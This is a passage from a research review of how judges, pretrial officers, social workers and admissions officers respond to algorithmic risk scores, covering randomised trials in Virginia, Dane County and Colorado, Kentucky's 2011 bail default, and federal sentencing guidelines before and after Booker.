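Few of these experiments varied training. Green and Chen gave every participant a tutorial and a comprehension test, and Portela and colleagues gave everyone three practice cases with the true outcome. Neither study had an untrained comparison group, so they can't show what the training added. They do show that a short introduction wasn't enough, since people who had correctly answered questions about the task still couldn't judge the tool's accuracy, and their decisions shifted without their noticing.

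The feedback in Lin and colleagues' experiment is the clearest example of randomly assigned training. It improved participants' predictions, especially for rare outcomes, but they were predicting without a tool. The experiment therefore can't show whether feedback would help an official notice that a particular score is wrong.

Training can change how much people trust a tool without improving their ability to detect its errors. In the earlier example, a judge who reversed ten predictions at random cut a tool's correct predictions from 80 in 100 to 74. A course on the tool's failures might make her more sceptical, so that she now reverses 30 at random. The trainer could report that she caught six errors instead of two, but she would also reverse 24 correct predictions, and her total would fall to 62. A better course would leave her reversing ten predictions but help her choose them, so that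 six of the ten were real errors. Her total would then be 82, better than the tool alone.

An experiment can tell these two courses apart only if it includes both right and wrong advice and records what people do with each. Portela and colleagues came closest to this. They sorted cases by whether the tool had estimated the risk about right, too high or too low, and measured how much people revised their answers. The number of cases a person had already done affected these revisions more than whether the tool was right. As participants went on, even their first estimates moved closer to the tool's. Practice therefore made people agree with the tool more, but there was little sign that they became better at spotting its mistakes.

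By contrast, when asked how much they would let a computer decide, most groups that had seen the tool's estimates wanted less automation after the experiment than before it. An agency that used a questionnaire about trust to test a training course could easily draw the wrong conclusion about how staff would behave.

Showing officials a tool's mistakes could lead them to reject its correct predictions too. Portela and colleagues cite research by Dietvorst and colleagues on "algorithm aversion", in which people may stop using an algorithm after seeing it make an error, even if it is more accurate than they are. Green and Chen add that people forgive other people's errors more readily than an algorithm's. A course that presents a few memorable failures could therefore produce the judge who reverses 30 predictions at random. Trainers could reduce this risk by mixing failures with successes in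 realistic proportions and by teaching a rule for recognising a failure, such as checking whether the defendant spent the relevant years in custody. None of the experiments described here tested such a course.

General lessons in statistics may do less than expected to help officials use risk tools well. Portela and colleagues gave participants three questions on probabilities and percentages. Almost all the data scientists got at least two right, compared with 59% of participants from the prison field. But people who did better on these questions didn't predict more accurately. Three questions are a crude test, though, and someone could still need statistics to explain a score to a judge.

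The way a tool displays risk can also affect its readers. Some users of the Catalan interface saw a percentage, while others saw a score from 0 to 10 that placed the person relative to other prisoners. Crowd workers in the second round reached 0.67 after advice in percentages and 0.62 after advice in relative scores, though the difference could be due to chance. Portela and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people thought a risk of violence was higher when it appeared as a frequency ("20 out of 100") than as a percentage. Training may be less effective if an agency teaches staff with one format and gives them software that uses another.

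### Facts outside the file

None of these experiments tests the situation in which domain expertise should matter most, when an official knows something decisive that the tool doesn't. Participants can't discover such a fact from a five-line description. The Catalan professionals complained about this. RisCanvi's items allow only "yes", "maybe" and "no", and in the experiment they couldn't question an answer or investigate the reasons for it, as they would at work. Their first estimates may have been no better than a crowd worker's because the experiment kept them from using most of their skills.

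Written cases also leave out information that would make officials' predictions worse. Lin and colleagues included only facts that help to predict reoffending. A real file also has victims' statements, lawyers' arguments and stray details about the defendant, and the judge can see how the defendant behaves in court. Some of that information is useful and some is misleading, so an experiment that selects the relevant facts for professionals can't show whether they would do better or worse with a full file.

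Lin and colleagues paid lay participants up to $5 for accurate predictions and penalised overestimates and underestimates equally, whereas probation officers are blamed mainly for underestimates. The participants overestimated rare outcomes even without that pressure, so officials might overestimate them more.

Workload is harder to assess. Green and Chen point out that judges often make bail decisions in just a few minutes, which isn't far from the pace of an online experiment. But their participants did only one short session of 30 decisions or 40 predictions. A judge may hear bail cases every week for years, and the experiments can't show whether she would eventually follow the score automatically or stop looking at it.

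Green and Chen defend lay experiments as an early test. They argue that participants in similar studies have behaved much as judges do with real risk tools, and that laboratory experiments can reveal problems before they affect defendants. These are good reasons for an agency to run such experiments before it adopts a tool, and to repeat them with its own staff. Trials on live cases are needed to find out whether better predictions lead to better decisions when real defendants are affected and officials may be blamed.

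## Randomised trials in working agencies

Few randomised trials have tested risk tools, decision rules or training with officials handling real cases. The trial most relevant to training and common criteria took place in Virginia, where some pretrial offices received a decision matrix with training and others carried on as before.

### A decision matrix for Virginia's pretrial officers

Virginia's 29 pretrial services agencies already shared a risk tool, the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument. It turns eight facts about a defendant, such as pending charges and a history of drug abuse, into a score from 0 to 9 and sorts the scores into five risk levels. But officers had no guidance on what to recommend to the judge at each risk level, so their recommendations were subjective. Danner, VanNostrand and Spruance (2015), in *Risk-Based Pretrial Release Recommendation and Supervision Guidelines*,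 tested the effect of giving some agencies a common rule.

The rule was a decision matrix called the Praxis. An officer looks up the defendant's risk level and which of eight categories the charge falls into, and the matching box shows whether to recommend release without money paid up front and how closely to supervise the defendant. For a defendant at average risk, the Praxis recommends such release on a drug charge but not on a firearm charge.

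The researchers randomly assigned each agency to one of four arms.

| Arm | Praxis, with training and support | Training in supervision techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | No |
| Praxis only | Yes | No |
| STEPS only | No | Yes |
| Praxis and STEPS | Yes | Yes |

Agencies in the Praxis arms received staff training, training events for other people in the local justice system, site visits at the start and every quarter, and monthly check-ins. STEPS (Strategies for Effective Pretrial Supervision) covered how officers deal with defendants after release. It encouraged officers to spend less of each meeting on compliance matters such as drug tests and more on the problems that lead people to offend. Its intensive training included classroom teaching, individual coaching, coaching based on audio recordings, webinars and direct observation.

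Training began in January 2013, and the new system was in full use for a year starting that July. Officers' recommendations and judges' decisions both changed.

| | Agencies without the Praxis | Agencies with the Praxis |
|---|---|---|
| Officers recommended release at first appearance | 23.9% | 37.6% |
| Judges granted release at first appearance | 8.9% | 14.5% |
| Defendants suited to the lightest supervision, by the matrix, who got it | 6.5% | 78.6% |

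Danner and colleagues describe officers with the Praxis as 2.3 times more likely to recommend release. That figure is an odds ratio, adjusted for risk level, charge and demographics, and it sounds larger than the plain change in percentages, a rise of 57%.

Officers followed the matrix's release recommendation in about 80% of cases. When they departed from it, they were almost always stricter, opposing release in 1,993 cases where the matrix recommended it and supporting release in only 87 where it did not. Officers in agencies with the Praxis alone followed the matrix 85% of the time, compared with 76% in agencies that also had STEPS. That gap is hard to interpret because each arm had only a handful of agencies, so a few sceptical offices could account for it.

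Judges were even stricter than the officers. Across all four arms, they released only about 29% of the defendants whom officers recommended for release at first appearance, so a common rule for officers had a limited effect on who was released. But judges in the Praxis areas did release more people, even after the researchers adjusted for the officer's recommendation, possibly because the training events influenced the judges directly.

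The effects on defendants' conduct were smaller. People under pretrial supervision in the Praxis agencies had 21% lower odds of missing court and 20% lower odds of a new arrest. If 4% of defendants would otherwise miss court, a 21% reduction in the odds would lower the rate to about 3.2%, or eight fewer people in every thousand. Technical violations, such as breaking a condition of release, showed no clear difference.

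These outcome figures are weaker evidence than the figures on recommendations. The comparison covers only defendants whom the agencies supervised. The Praxis changed who was released and who was supervised, so the two groups may have differed in ways that adjusting for risk level and charge couldn't remove.

### Whether the training or the matrix made the difference

The Virginia trial can't separate the effect of the matrix from the effect of the training on it, because every agency that got one also got the other. A lesson on how rarely low-risk defendants miss court might have made officers more willing to recommend release even without a matrix, or a printed copy of the matrix might have worked just as well without the site visits. But the supervision figures suggest that the matrix mattered, since general training could hardly have led officers to choose its exact levels so often.

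The STEPS-only arm tested training by itself, but the training covered supervising defendants and had little to do with reading a score. It had no detectable effect on missed hearings, new arrests or technical violations. Danner and colleagues did find that defendants missed court less often if their officers reported using the STEPS skills at least five times. Eight of those 448 defendants (1.8%) missed court, compared with 4.1% of defendants whose officers had no training or reported no use of the skills. But officers chose when to use the skills and may have used them more with cooperative people. The analysis also made 16 comparisons, across four levels of use and four outcomes, so one may well look significant by chance.

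Danner and colleagues didn't measure variation between officers, which common criteria are supposed to reduce. An adherence rate of 80% could mean that every officer followed the matrix in eight cases out of ten, or that four officers always followed it while a fifth ignored it. In the second case, a defendant's prospects would still depend on which officer got his file.

Megan Stevenson, an economist and law professor, has objected that the trial had few units, that the report on it is thin and that its authors had ties to the tool's designer. The number of units matters because the researchers randomised agencies, and cases from one agency tend to resemble each other. A standard formula shows how much information this costs:

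design effect = 1 + (cases per agency − 1) × share of variation that lies between agencies

The trial had 32,760 recommendations, or about 1,130 per agency. If 5% of the variation lay between agencies, the design effect would be about 57, and the cases would contain only as much information as 570 independent ones. On that assumption, the rise in officers' recommendations would still be too large to attribute to chance. The judges' result would be of borderline significance, and the drop in missed hearings could easily be due to chance. The published regressions appear to treat every case as independent, so they overstate the statistical significance of the results.

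This problem is made worse by the lack of release rates from before the trial in any of the tables, so readers can't check whether the agencies in the Praxis arms were already more lenient. VanNostrand had co-written earlier reports on both the risk tool and the guidelines, and her firm had helped the state develop the guidelines. These ties don't make the findings wrong, but they are a good reason to want an independent team to repeat the trial.

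### One judge in Dane County

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. At an arrested person's first hearing, a court official chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets the person go home on a promise to return. In about half of cases, chosen at random, the official also received a printout with the PSA scores and the recommendation from the county's decision framework. The trial randomised only this printout, so it can't show what training adds.

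*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) reports on 2,262 arrests from the first year. When the printout indicated low risk, the official was somewhat less likely to require cash bail or tended to set a lower amount. The opposite was generally true when it indicated high risk. Greiner and colleagues found no significant difference in days in jail, missed hearings, new arrests or measures of racial fairness, but they cautioned that they had only about a fifth of the information they expected to collect.

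They also found that the types and amounts of bail varied much less when the official had the printout. Making bail depend more on risk should, by itself, spread the amounts out, but the overall variation can still fall if similar defendants start to get similar bail. Suppose two low-risk defendants get bail of $0 and $600 without the printout, and two high-risk defendants get $300 and $900. With the printout, the low-risk pair get $200 and $300 and the high-risk pair get $600 and $700. The gap between the pairs' averages grows from $300 to $400, yet the four amounts are closer together overall. The printout may have made the official more consistent in this way, although a few very large bail amounts in the comparison group could produce the same pattern.

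Researchers then asked whether the official made fewer mistakes. This is difficult to answer because nobody can observe how a person given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. An invented example with 1,000 people in each group shows how random assignment gets around this problem.

| | Without the printout | With the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Given a signature bond | 700 | 720 |
| Of these, missed court or were arrested again | 120 | 110 |
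| Given cash bail | 300 | 280 |

Let T be the number of people in each group who would get into trouble on a signature bond. T is unknown, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups. Without the printout, the official imposed cash bail on 300 people, including T − 120 who would have got into trouble on a signature bond. The other 300 − (T − 120), or 420 − T, got cash bail needlessly. With the printout, 280 people got cash bail, and the needless number was 280 − (T − 110), or 390 − T. T cancels out in the subtraction, so the group with the printout had 30 fewer needless cash bails, as well as ten fewer mistaken releases. The method assumes that the printout affects people's conduct only through the official's decision.

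In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases from the trial and found no significant change in decision errors. The judge's decisions matched the recommendations about 70% of the time, but much of that agreement could be due to chance. If signature bonds made up 75% of both the decisions and the recommendations, the two would match 62.5% of the time even if they were unrelated.

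An earlier analysis by Imai and colleagues, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect. It found tentative signs that the printout made the judge more lenient towards women at every risk level and stricter towards men with high scores, although the PSA doesn't use sex as an input. It also suggested that the recommendations may be unnecessarily severe unless a county places enough weight on preventing missed hearings and new crimes, so the judge's departures from them weren't necessarily errors.

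According to *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), the research by Imai and colleagues evaluates only one judge. It therefore can't show whether the PSA makes different judges' decisions more alike, and one judge's response is a poor guide to the tool's effect across a state such as Kentucky, where many judges use it. Because the same judge decided cases with and without the printout, she may also have learned which facts the PSA counts and considered them in every case, which would make the measured effect smaller than the real one.

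The results fit the wider research on courts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had "at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions", and their assessment includes work on Virginia's separate sentencing tool. They point to high rates of judicial override and say there is little evidence on when overrides make decisions better or worse. Their review connects findings from several fields without an exhaustive search, so it may have missed some studies. It also covers only criminal justice, and trials in child protection have been more encouraging.

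### Child protection teams with a score

Grimon and Mills ran their trial in one of Colorado's largest counties from November 2020 to March 2022. When somebody reports possible abuse or neglect, a team of about five social workers decides whether to send an investigator. Around 170 workers served on these teams during the trial. The researchers randomised 4,681 children by household, so a team could see a risk score for some families but not others.

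The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted whether the agency would remove the child from home within two years. It relied mainly on the household's past contact with child protection and did not use the current allegation. Workers trained on examples that taught them to recognise cases like Meehl's broken leg, where a fact missing from the score should override it. State law requires an investigation when there is a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the child has no history and thus a low score. A child with a long history may score 20, but the team shouldn't investigate if the new allegation doesn't meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect.

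The county also applied this lesson in the meeting. Someone read the full allegation aloud before anyone looked at the score, and the team then talked until it reached a unanimous decision. Consulting the tool was voluntary, but meeting notes record the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

Injury-related hospital admissions were 21% lower among children whose teams could see a score. The teams investigated about the same share of families as before, roughly 30%, but more of their investigations involved children who were likely to come to harm. Surprisingly, they did not investigate more of the children with high scores. The meeting notes suggest that, with the score, workers spent less effort piecing together a family's history and had more time to consider what had changed. Most of the gains came in complex cases, including those where workers had said they were unsure.

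Grimon and Mills's trial is some of the best evidence that officials with domain expertise can add something to a score. It also counts against one kind of common criterion, a score above which an investigation is mandatory. They estimated what would have happened if the county had used such a rule, and concluded that workers who used the score at their own discretion probably did better. That conclusion is less secure than the main result because no team worked under such a rule, so it depends on statistical modelling.

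The main result is also somewhat fragile. The improvement on an index of six kinds of hospital visit was 0.05 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.046, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Grimon and Mills estimated the fall in injuries at 29% in a January 2025 version of the paper, then revised it to 21%. One of the tool's developers also helps lead the research programme that includes the trial, although the researchers registered the outcomes in advance and used hospital records that the developers didn't have.

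The trial also can't show how much the training contributed, because there was no untrained group. The workers knew that the score didn't rise in proportion to the chance of removal, which was 14% for a score of 15 and 48% for a score of 20. Yet they seem to have discussed only the score, although the percentage was on the same screen and "15 out of 20" sounds far more dangerous than 14%.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a second trial, which covered 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors there received a score alongside the usual records. Foster care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. In Colorado, by contrast, teams had improved their decisions without more investigations or services for children with high scores. The difference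 could be due to training, local policy, the tools, or whether supervisors or teams saw the score.

### Admissions officers and arbitrary scores

Creel and Hellman's proposal to vary models relies on the fact that equally accurate models can score the same person differently. This also means that a person's score depends partly on developers' arbitrary choices, and experts who rely on the score may carry that arbitrariness into their decisions.

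Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested this at a selective American university during its 2021–22 admissions cycle. They built two models with the same inputs and methods but slightly different historical data. Each model estimated an applicant's chance of admission and converted it into a score from 1 to 10. The models were about equally accurate overall, yet they gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants. For each of 19,545 applications, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw. They wanted to measure what they call algorithmic sensitivity:

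algorithmic sensitivity = admission rate with the more favourable score − admission rate with the less favourable score

Suppose one model gives 1,000 applicants an 8 and the other gives them a 6. Officers see the 8 for half of the applicants and the 6 for the rest. If they admit 120 of the first 500 and 100 of the second, the sensitivity is 4 percentage points. If they admit 100 from each half, it is zero. The actual sensitivity was close to zero on average, even when the two models disagreed substantially.

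This is reassuring about experienced readers, but it has at least two explanations. The officers may have weighed the score sensibly against essays, recommendation letters and the applicant's background, or they may have ignored it. Every application in Lee and colleagues' experiment came with a score, so there was no way to tell whether scores were useful at all. The experiment also had no inexperienced readers for comparison, so it is hard to credit the result to expertise.

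The university's policy probably mattered too. The university used the scores as a rough signal for allocating attention, and no score automatically advanced or eliminated anybody. If it had rejected everyone below 7, applicants who got an 8 from one model and a 6 from the other would have been rejected or kept depending on which model the university happened to use. A strict common threshold therefore carries any arbitrariness in the scores into the decisions. An agency that wants such a threshold should check how often an equally good model would put people on the other side of it.

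### Average effects and individual officials

All these trials are much better at estimating a tool's average effect than at showing how officials differ. An average can hide large differences. Suppose two judges each detain 30% of defendants without a tool, but with it one detains 20% and the other 40%. If they hear equal numbers of cases, the average effect on detention is zero, even though the tool has created a gap of 20 percentage points between them.

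Measuring each official's response takes many more cases. In the Colorado trial, teams of about five considered 2,832 referrals, or an average of roughly 83 for each of the 170 workers, about half of them with a score. With so few, an estimate of the score's effect on one worker's rate of investigation would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Team members also decided together and weren't assigned to teams at random, so the estimate would partly reflect the worker's colleagues.

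A trial of common decision criteria would need to assign cases to officials at random, with enough cases per official to estimate each one's rate of release or investigation. Researchers could then compare how much those rates vary among officials who use a shared matrix and among those who don't. To separate the effect of the matrix from that of training, they would need four groups of officials, given the matrix, the training, both or neither. Researchers can't randomly assign experience, but an agency could randomly assign incoming cases to new and experienced officers and compare their decisions on cases with the same scores.

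## Laws that gave every judge the same starting point

Legislatures sometimes change the rules for a whole court system on a single day, which lets researchers compare hundreds of thousands of decisions from before and after. Kentucky gave its judges a common default for bail in 2011. Congress gave federal judges a common sentencing table in the 1980s, which did not involve a risk tool, and the Supreme Court made it optional in 2005.

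### Kentucky's default for bail

Kentucky courts have used algorithms to assess defendants' risk before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes how bail worked there in early 2011. A pretrial officer interviewed the defendant and filled in a checklist of yes-or-no questions, mostly about his criminal record. A total of 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. The officer phoned a judge within 24 hours of the booking, and the judge decided on bail in a few minutes. The officer could mention the risk level but didn't have to.

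From June 2011, House Bill 463 required the judge on that phone call to consider the defendant's risk level. The default for anyone at low or moderate risk became a non-financial bond, which lets a defendant go home without paying anything first. The law set no default for high-risk defendants. A judge could still demand money from a low-risk defendant by giving the officer a reason as brief as "flight risk".

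The default called for release without payment far more often than judges had been granting it. About 90% of cases fell in the low or moderate bands, but judges had been granting release without payment in only 32% of all cases. Albright calculates that a cut-off of 4 points instead of 14 would have matched their existing practice. The checklist would have worked equally well with either number, so by choosing 14 the state decided to have more people released without payment.

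In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson studied the results using records of about one million Kentucky cases. The use of non-financial bonds rose from 35% to 57% for low-risk defendants and from 15% to 31% for moderate-risk defendants. Yet the share of defendants who got out of jail within three days rose by only 4 percentage points.

These results fit together if most of the people who no longer had to pay would have found the money anyway. Suppose judges stop asking for money from 20 defendants in every 100. If 16 of the 20 would have paid within three days, only four more people get out. The other 16 keep their money, which may matter a lot to them. Judges may also have set higher amounts for the people who still had to pay. Stevenson found that the small rise in releases came with more missed hearings and more pretrial crime.

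By January 2016, more than half of the rise in non-financial bonds had disappeared. In a later brief on the same law, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63% to 67%, then fell below its pre-law level within a couple of years. If judges had followed the default every time, the rate would have risen by 37 points.

### Counties, judges and race

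Stevenson found that white defendants in Kentucky gained more from the law than Black defendants did, largely because judges in rural, mostly white counties relaxed bail more than judges in racially mixed urban counties. Once she accounted for regional trends, she found that the law had no effect on racial disparities in detention.

Geography alone can produce such a gap. In an invented example, judges in two counties initially grant non-financial bonds to 30% of defendants of each race. The law then raises the rate to 60% in the first county and leaves it at 30% in the second.

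| | White defendants | Black defendants | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rural county | 900 | 100 | 30% | 60% |
| Urban county | 500 | 500 | 30% | 30% |

Across both counties, the rate for white defendants rises from 30% to 49%, while the rate for Black defendants rises from 30% to 35%. No judge has treated anyone differently because of race, but a Black defendant in the urban county is still right to complain that the state's common rule did not help him.

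Individual judges also differed widely under the law. Stevenson and Doleac found that the median judge granted non-financial release to only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants, rejecting the default about two-thirds of the time. Some judges granted it to more than 70% and others to almost none. They give no matching figures from before the law, so the spread may have been wider or narrower then.

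Years later, a defendant's chance of release still depended on where police arrested him. The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice* reports that in 2018, after the state had switched to the PSA, courts granted non-financial release in 11% of cases in Henderson County and 52% in neighbouring Daviess County. Across the state, rates ranged from 5% to 68%. Different caseloads may explain some of this, but defendants in neighbouring counties are unlikely to differ that much.

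### How Albright separated the recommendation from the prediction

A judge who receives a score and a recommendation together may react to either. The printout in the Dane County trial contained both, which made their effects hard to separate. In Kentucky, the risk levels existed before judges had any recommendation to follow, so researchers can study the effect of adding the recommendation.

Albright used about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, a period when Kentucky calculated the score the same way. Albright first compared low- and moderate-risk defendants, who got the new default, with high-risk defendants, who didn't. Non-financial bonds for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 15 percentage points relative to the high-risk group, from a starting rate of 31%, an increase of about half.

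Albright next looked at people close to the cut-offs. A defendant with 13 points is barely less risky than one with 14, but after the law only the one with 13 got a recommendation for release without money. The two also had different labels, "moderate" and "high", and the one with 14 was more likely to have a felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, so Albright could subtract their effect. The table gives the advantage, in percentage points, of being just below each cut-off.

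| Cut-off | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high, where the recommendation ends | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |
| Low to moderate, with the same recommendation on both sides | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

In the first row, the advantage grew by 6.2 percentage points when the recommendation was introduced. Only 16% of people with a score of 14 got non-financial bonds, so this is a relative increase of almost 40%.

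Some of that may still be due to the label, because before the law some judges never asked for the risk level. Albright used the second row to find out how many. At the lower cut-off only the label changes, and before the law its effect was 7.9 ÷ 9.9, or 80%, of what it became once judges had to consider it. This suggests that judges were already using the risk levels in about 80% of cases. The recommendation's own effect is then:

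recommendation effect = 6.2 − 0.20 × effect of the label

The label's effect at the upper cut-off was at most 8.1 points (6.5 ÷ 0.80), so the recommendation accounts for at least 4.6 points. Albright's final estimate is therefore that the recommendation made judges 30 to 40% more likely to release a borderline defendant without money bail. The 80% figure is rough. The 2.0-point change behind it could be due to chance, and the figure assumes that judges used the labels equally often at both cut-offs.

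A simpler check supports the same conclusion. Albright looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who scored zero on the risk assessment. Every judge could already tell that these defendants were low risk, and two-thirds of the defendants were getting non-financial bonds before the law. That share rose by about 15 percentage points after the law, although judges can't have learned much about these defendants from the label.

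### Why the default moved judges

Albright thinks the recommendation protected judges from blame. If a judge releases someone on her own initiative and he commits a crime, the mistake is hers, but if she followed the recommendation, she can say it came from the legislature.

The earlier threshold formula gives a sense of how much this could matter. For a judge with a 30% limit, a bad release counts about 2.3 times as much as a needless detention. If the default halves the personal consequences she faces for a bad release, that ratio falls to about 1.2 and her limit rises to about 46%. She would then release many more people without changing her opinion of how dangerous they were.

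The results rule out the theory that recommendations matter only as information, but they don't prove that blame is the reason. The law also made money bail slightly more work, since a judge now had to give a reason for it. Some judges may simply have done what the legislature asked. Any of the three would produce a rise for low- and moderate-risk defendants and no change for the rest.

Some evidence from another agency suggests that removing a recommendation to release people has the opposite effect to adding one. Albright cites David Hausman's research on US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, where release rates fell by 50% after the agency's risk tool stopped recommending release. The agency changed its predictions at the same time, so Hausman couldn't separate the effects of the two changes.

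Albright found in an earlier working paper, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), that even the same judge was more likely to reject the default for a moderate-risk Black defendant than for a similar white defendant. Criminal Legal News quotes Stevenson as saying that judges interpreted "moderate risk" as low risk for white defendants and as a signal of higher risk for Black defendants.

Albright's finding is compatible with Stevenson's because Albright measured overrides and Stevenson measured detention. If a judge rejects the default for a Black defendant and sets bail at $200, and the defendant pays it that afternoon, the case counts as an override in Albright's data but not as a detention in Stevenson's.

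Court records don't show what the officer told the judge on the phone, so some of these overrides may have rested on real differences between defendants. But nobody can check that when a judge can justify an override with just the words "flight risk." The Intercept (2020) describes a man arrested for burglary at the house where he lived in Hardin County. The authorities thought he might flee partly because he came from Louisville, about an hour's drive away. A judge could give the same two-word reason for him and for the man at the airport with a one-way ticket.

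### Why the effect faded

Nobody has tested why judges went back to their old habits, but several reasons are plausible. Judges could easily depart from the default. Nobody oversaw how they used or rejected the risk assessments, according to Criminal Legal News, so a judge who had drifted back to money bail would not have been told. Criminal Legal News also reports that later changes in the law gave judges more leeway.

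Judges also had reasons to drift from the law's starting point. Stevenson and Doleac point out that Kentucky's judges stand for election, and that voters are commonly thought to punish a judge for releasing someone who commits a crime but may not notice when she jails someone harmless. The law probably protects judges less than it appears to, because after a notorious crime an opponent can truthfully say that the judge was free to set money bail and chose not to.

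They contrast Kentucky with New Jersey, where the governor appoints judges, two successive governors championed reform, and jail populations fell steeply. The method of appointment may well have helped, but New Jersey also has stricter rules on detention and on departures from the recommendation. Two states are too few to show which difference mattered more.

Kentucky later took some cases away from judges. According to the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy, people with low or moderate scores are now released automatically on most misdemeanour charges, without seeing a judge. Judges can't weaken this kind of rule over time by overriding it, but nobody gets a chance to notice a warning sign the score misses, such as a plane ticket.

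### The federal sentencing table

Federal sentencing is a useful comparison because its common criteria were much stricter. Until the late 1980s, a federal judge could choose almost any sentence up to the legal maximum for the crime, and a parole board later decided how much of it the prisoner served. The Sentencing Reform Act of 1984 abolished parole for future offenses and set up a commission to write sentencing guidelines, which took effect in November 1987.

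The guidelines are a grid with 43 offence levels down the side and six categories of criminal history across the top. For an offence at level 20, the range is 33 to 41 months for someone with little or no record and 41 to 51 months for someone in the third category. The judge could choose any sentence within the range. To go outside it, the judge had to identify something unusual that the commission hadn't adequately taken into account, and either side could appeal.

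Anderson, Kling and Stith, in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (1999), tested whether the guidelines brought judges' sentences closer together. They compared the average prison sentences of judges with similar caseloads. If each judge in a courthouse receives a similar mix of crimes, a lasting gap between their averages comes from the judges. Two typical judges differed by about 17%, or 4.9 months, in 1986–87, and by about 11%, or 3.9 months, under the guidelines in 1988–93.

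Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback (1999), in *Effect of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines on Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, also found a modest improvement. The share of variation in sentences that came from judges' general leniency or severity roughly halved, from a little over 2% to a little over 1%. These shares are small because most of the variation comes from differences between the crimes, which range from minor fraud to large-scale drug trafficking. A defendant assigned to a harsher judge may still serve several extra months.

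The figures from Anderson and colleagues also show that sentences became longer as the differences between judges shrank. The earlier difference of 4.9 months was 17% of the average sentence, so the average was about 29 months. The later difference of 3.9 months was 11%, so the average had risen to about 35 months.

The figures may overstate how much the differences between judges shrank, because they measure the sentence the judge announced. Before the guidelines, the parole board could offset some of the difference between harsh and lenient judges by giving early release to prisoners with long sentences. Afterwards, prisoners served most of the sentence the judge gave them.

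### After Booker

In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that the mandatory guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, because judges were raising the maximum sentence based on facts that no jury had found. The Court therefore made the guidelines advisory. Judges must still calculate and consider the range, but they can choose a different sentence. In further rulings in 2007, the Court told appeal courts to give judges more latitude.

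This is the reverse of the Kentucky experiment, because a common rule became weaker. Crystal Yang studied the change in *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (2014), using data on almost 400,000 defendants linked to the judges who sentenced them. Before *Booker*, a judge one standard deviation harsher than average gave sentences 2.8 months longer than the average judge. After the 2007 rulings, the difference was 5.9 months.

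Yang's measure differs from the one Anderson and colleagues used, but it can be roughly converted. If judges' averages follow a bell curve, the expected gap between two judges picked at random is about 1.13 times the standard deviation. By that conversion, the gap would have grown from 3.2 months to 6.7, more than the 4.9 months before the guidelines existed. Sentences were longer by then and the samples differ, so this doesn't show that judges disagreed more in relative terms than they had in 1986.

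Judges also differed in how they used their new freedom, which an average does not show. In *Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparity After Booker* (2010), the law professor Ryan Scott examined the federal court in Boston. Some judges there sentenced below the guideline range about as rarely as before, in as few as 16% of cases, while others did so in as many as 53%.

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Intra-City Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices* (2019) compared judges within each of 30 cities between 2005 and 2017. It concluded that in most of these cities, sentence length depended increasingly on which judge got the case. The commission writes the guidelines and has an interest in judges following them, but its conclusion matches Yang's.

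### Discretion in other hands

The oldest complaint about the guidelines is that they moved discretion from judges to prosecutors. If the charge largely determines the sentence, the prosecutor, who chooses the charge, has a great deal of control over the sentence.

Suppose police catch two men selling drugs with a gun in the car. Both have clean records, and both drug offences are at level 20. The first man's prosecutor also charges him with carrying a gun during a drug crime, which by law adds at least five years to the drug sentence. The second man's prosecutor leaves that charge out, so the gun raises his offence level by only two.

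| | Range for the drug offence | Added by the gun charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor adds the gun charge | 33–41 months | 60 months | 93–101 months |
| Prosecutor leaves it out | 41–51 months | 0 | 41–51 months |

A judge who follows the guidelines exactly will give the first man about twice as long in prison. A study comparing judges could find no difference between them, because the difference arose before the case reached court. Judges must decide in public and give reasons, but prosecutors rarely have to explain why they left out a charge.

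Yang found that prosecutors' choices still mattered after *Booker*. They didn't apply mandatory minimum sentences uniformly to the cases that qualified, and their decisions appeared to depend on which judge had the case. Some of what looks like disagreement between judges may therefore be prosecutors reacting to judges, so she doubts that restricting judges' discretion again would make sentences as consistent as its supporters expect.

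Other officials influence the sentence too. A probation officer calculates the guideline range for the judge, and two officers may disagree about the quantity of drugs involved or the defendant's role in the crime. Albright describes research by Bushway, Owens and Piehl on cases in which somebody had miscalculated the guideline sentence. They found that recommendations that were too high or too low by mistake still affected the prison sentences judges gave, even though the guidelines were advisory and the judges had the same files in front of them.

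### Uniformly harsh sentences

Critics also object that the guidelines made some sentences uniformly too long. For two decades, federal law treated one gram of crack cocaine like 100 grams of powder cocaine. Congress wrote this ratio into the mandatory minimums in 1986, and the commission built the guidelines around it. Someone with 5 grams of crack therefore faced the same five-year minimum as someone with 500 grams of powder. Most people convicted of crack offences were Black.

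Consistency did not help these defendants, because the guidelines reduced noise but entrenched a large bias, the two terms in the earlier error formula. Some of them could have benefited from being assigned a lenient judge, but the guidelines were meant to remove that kind of luck.

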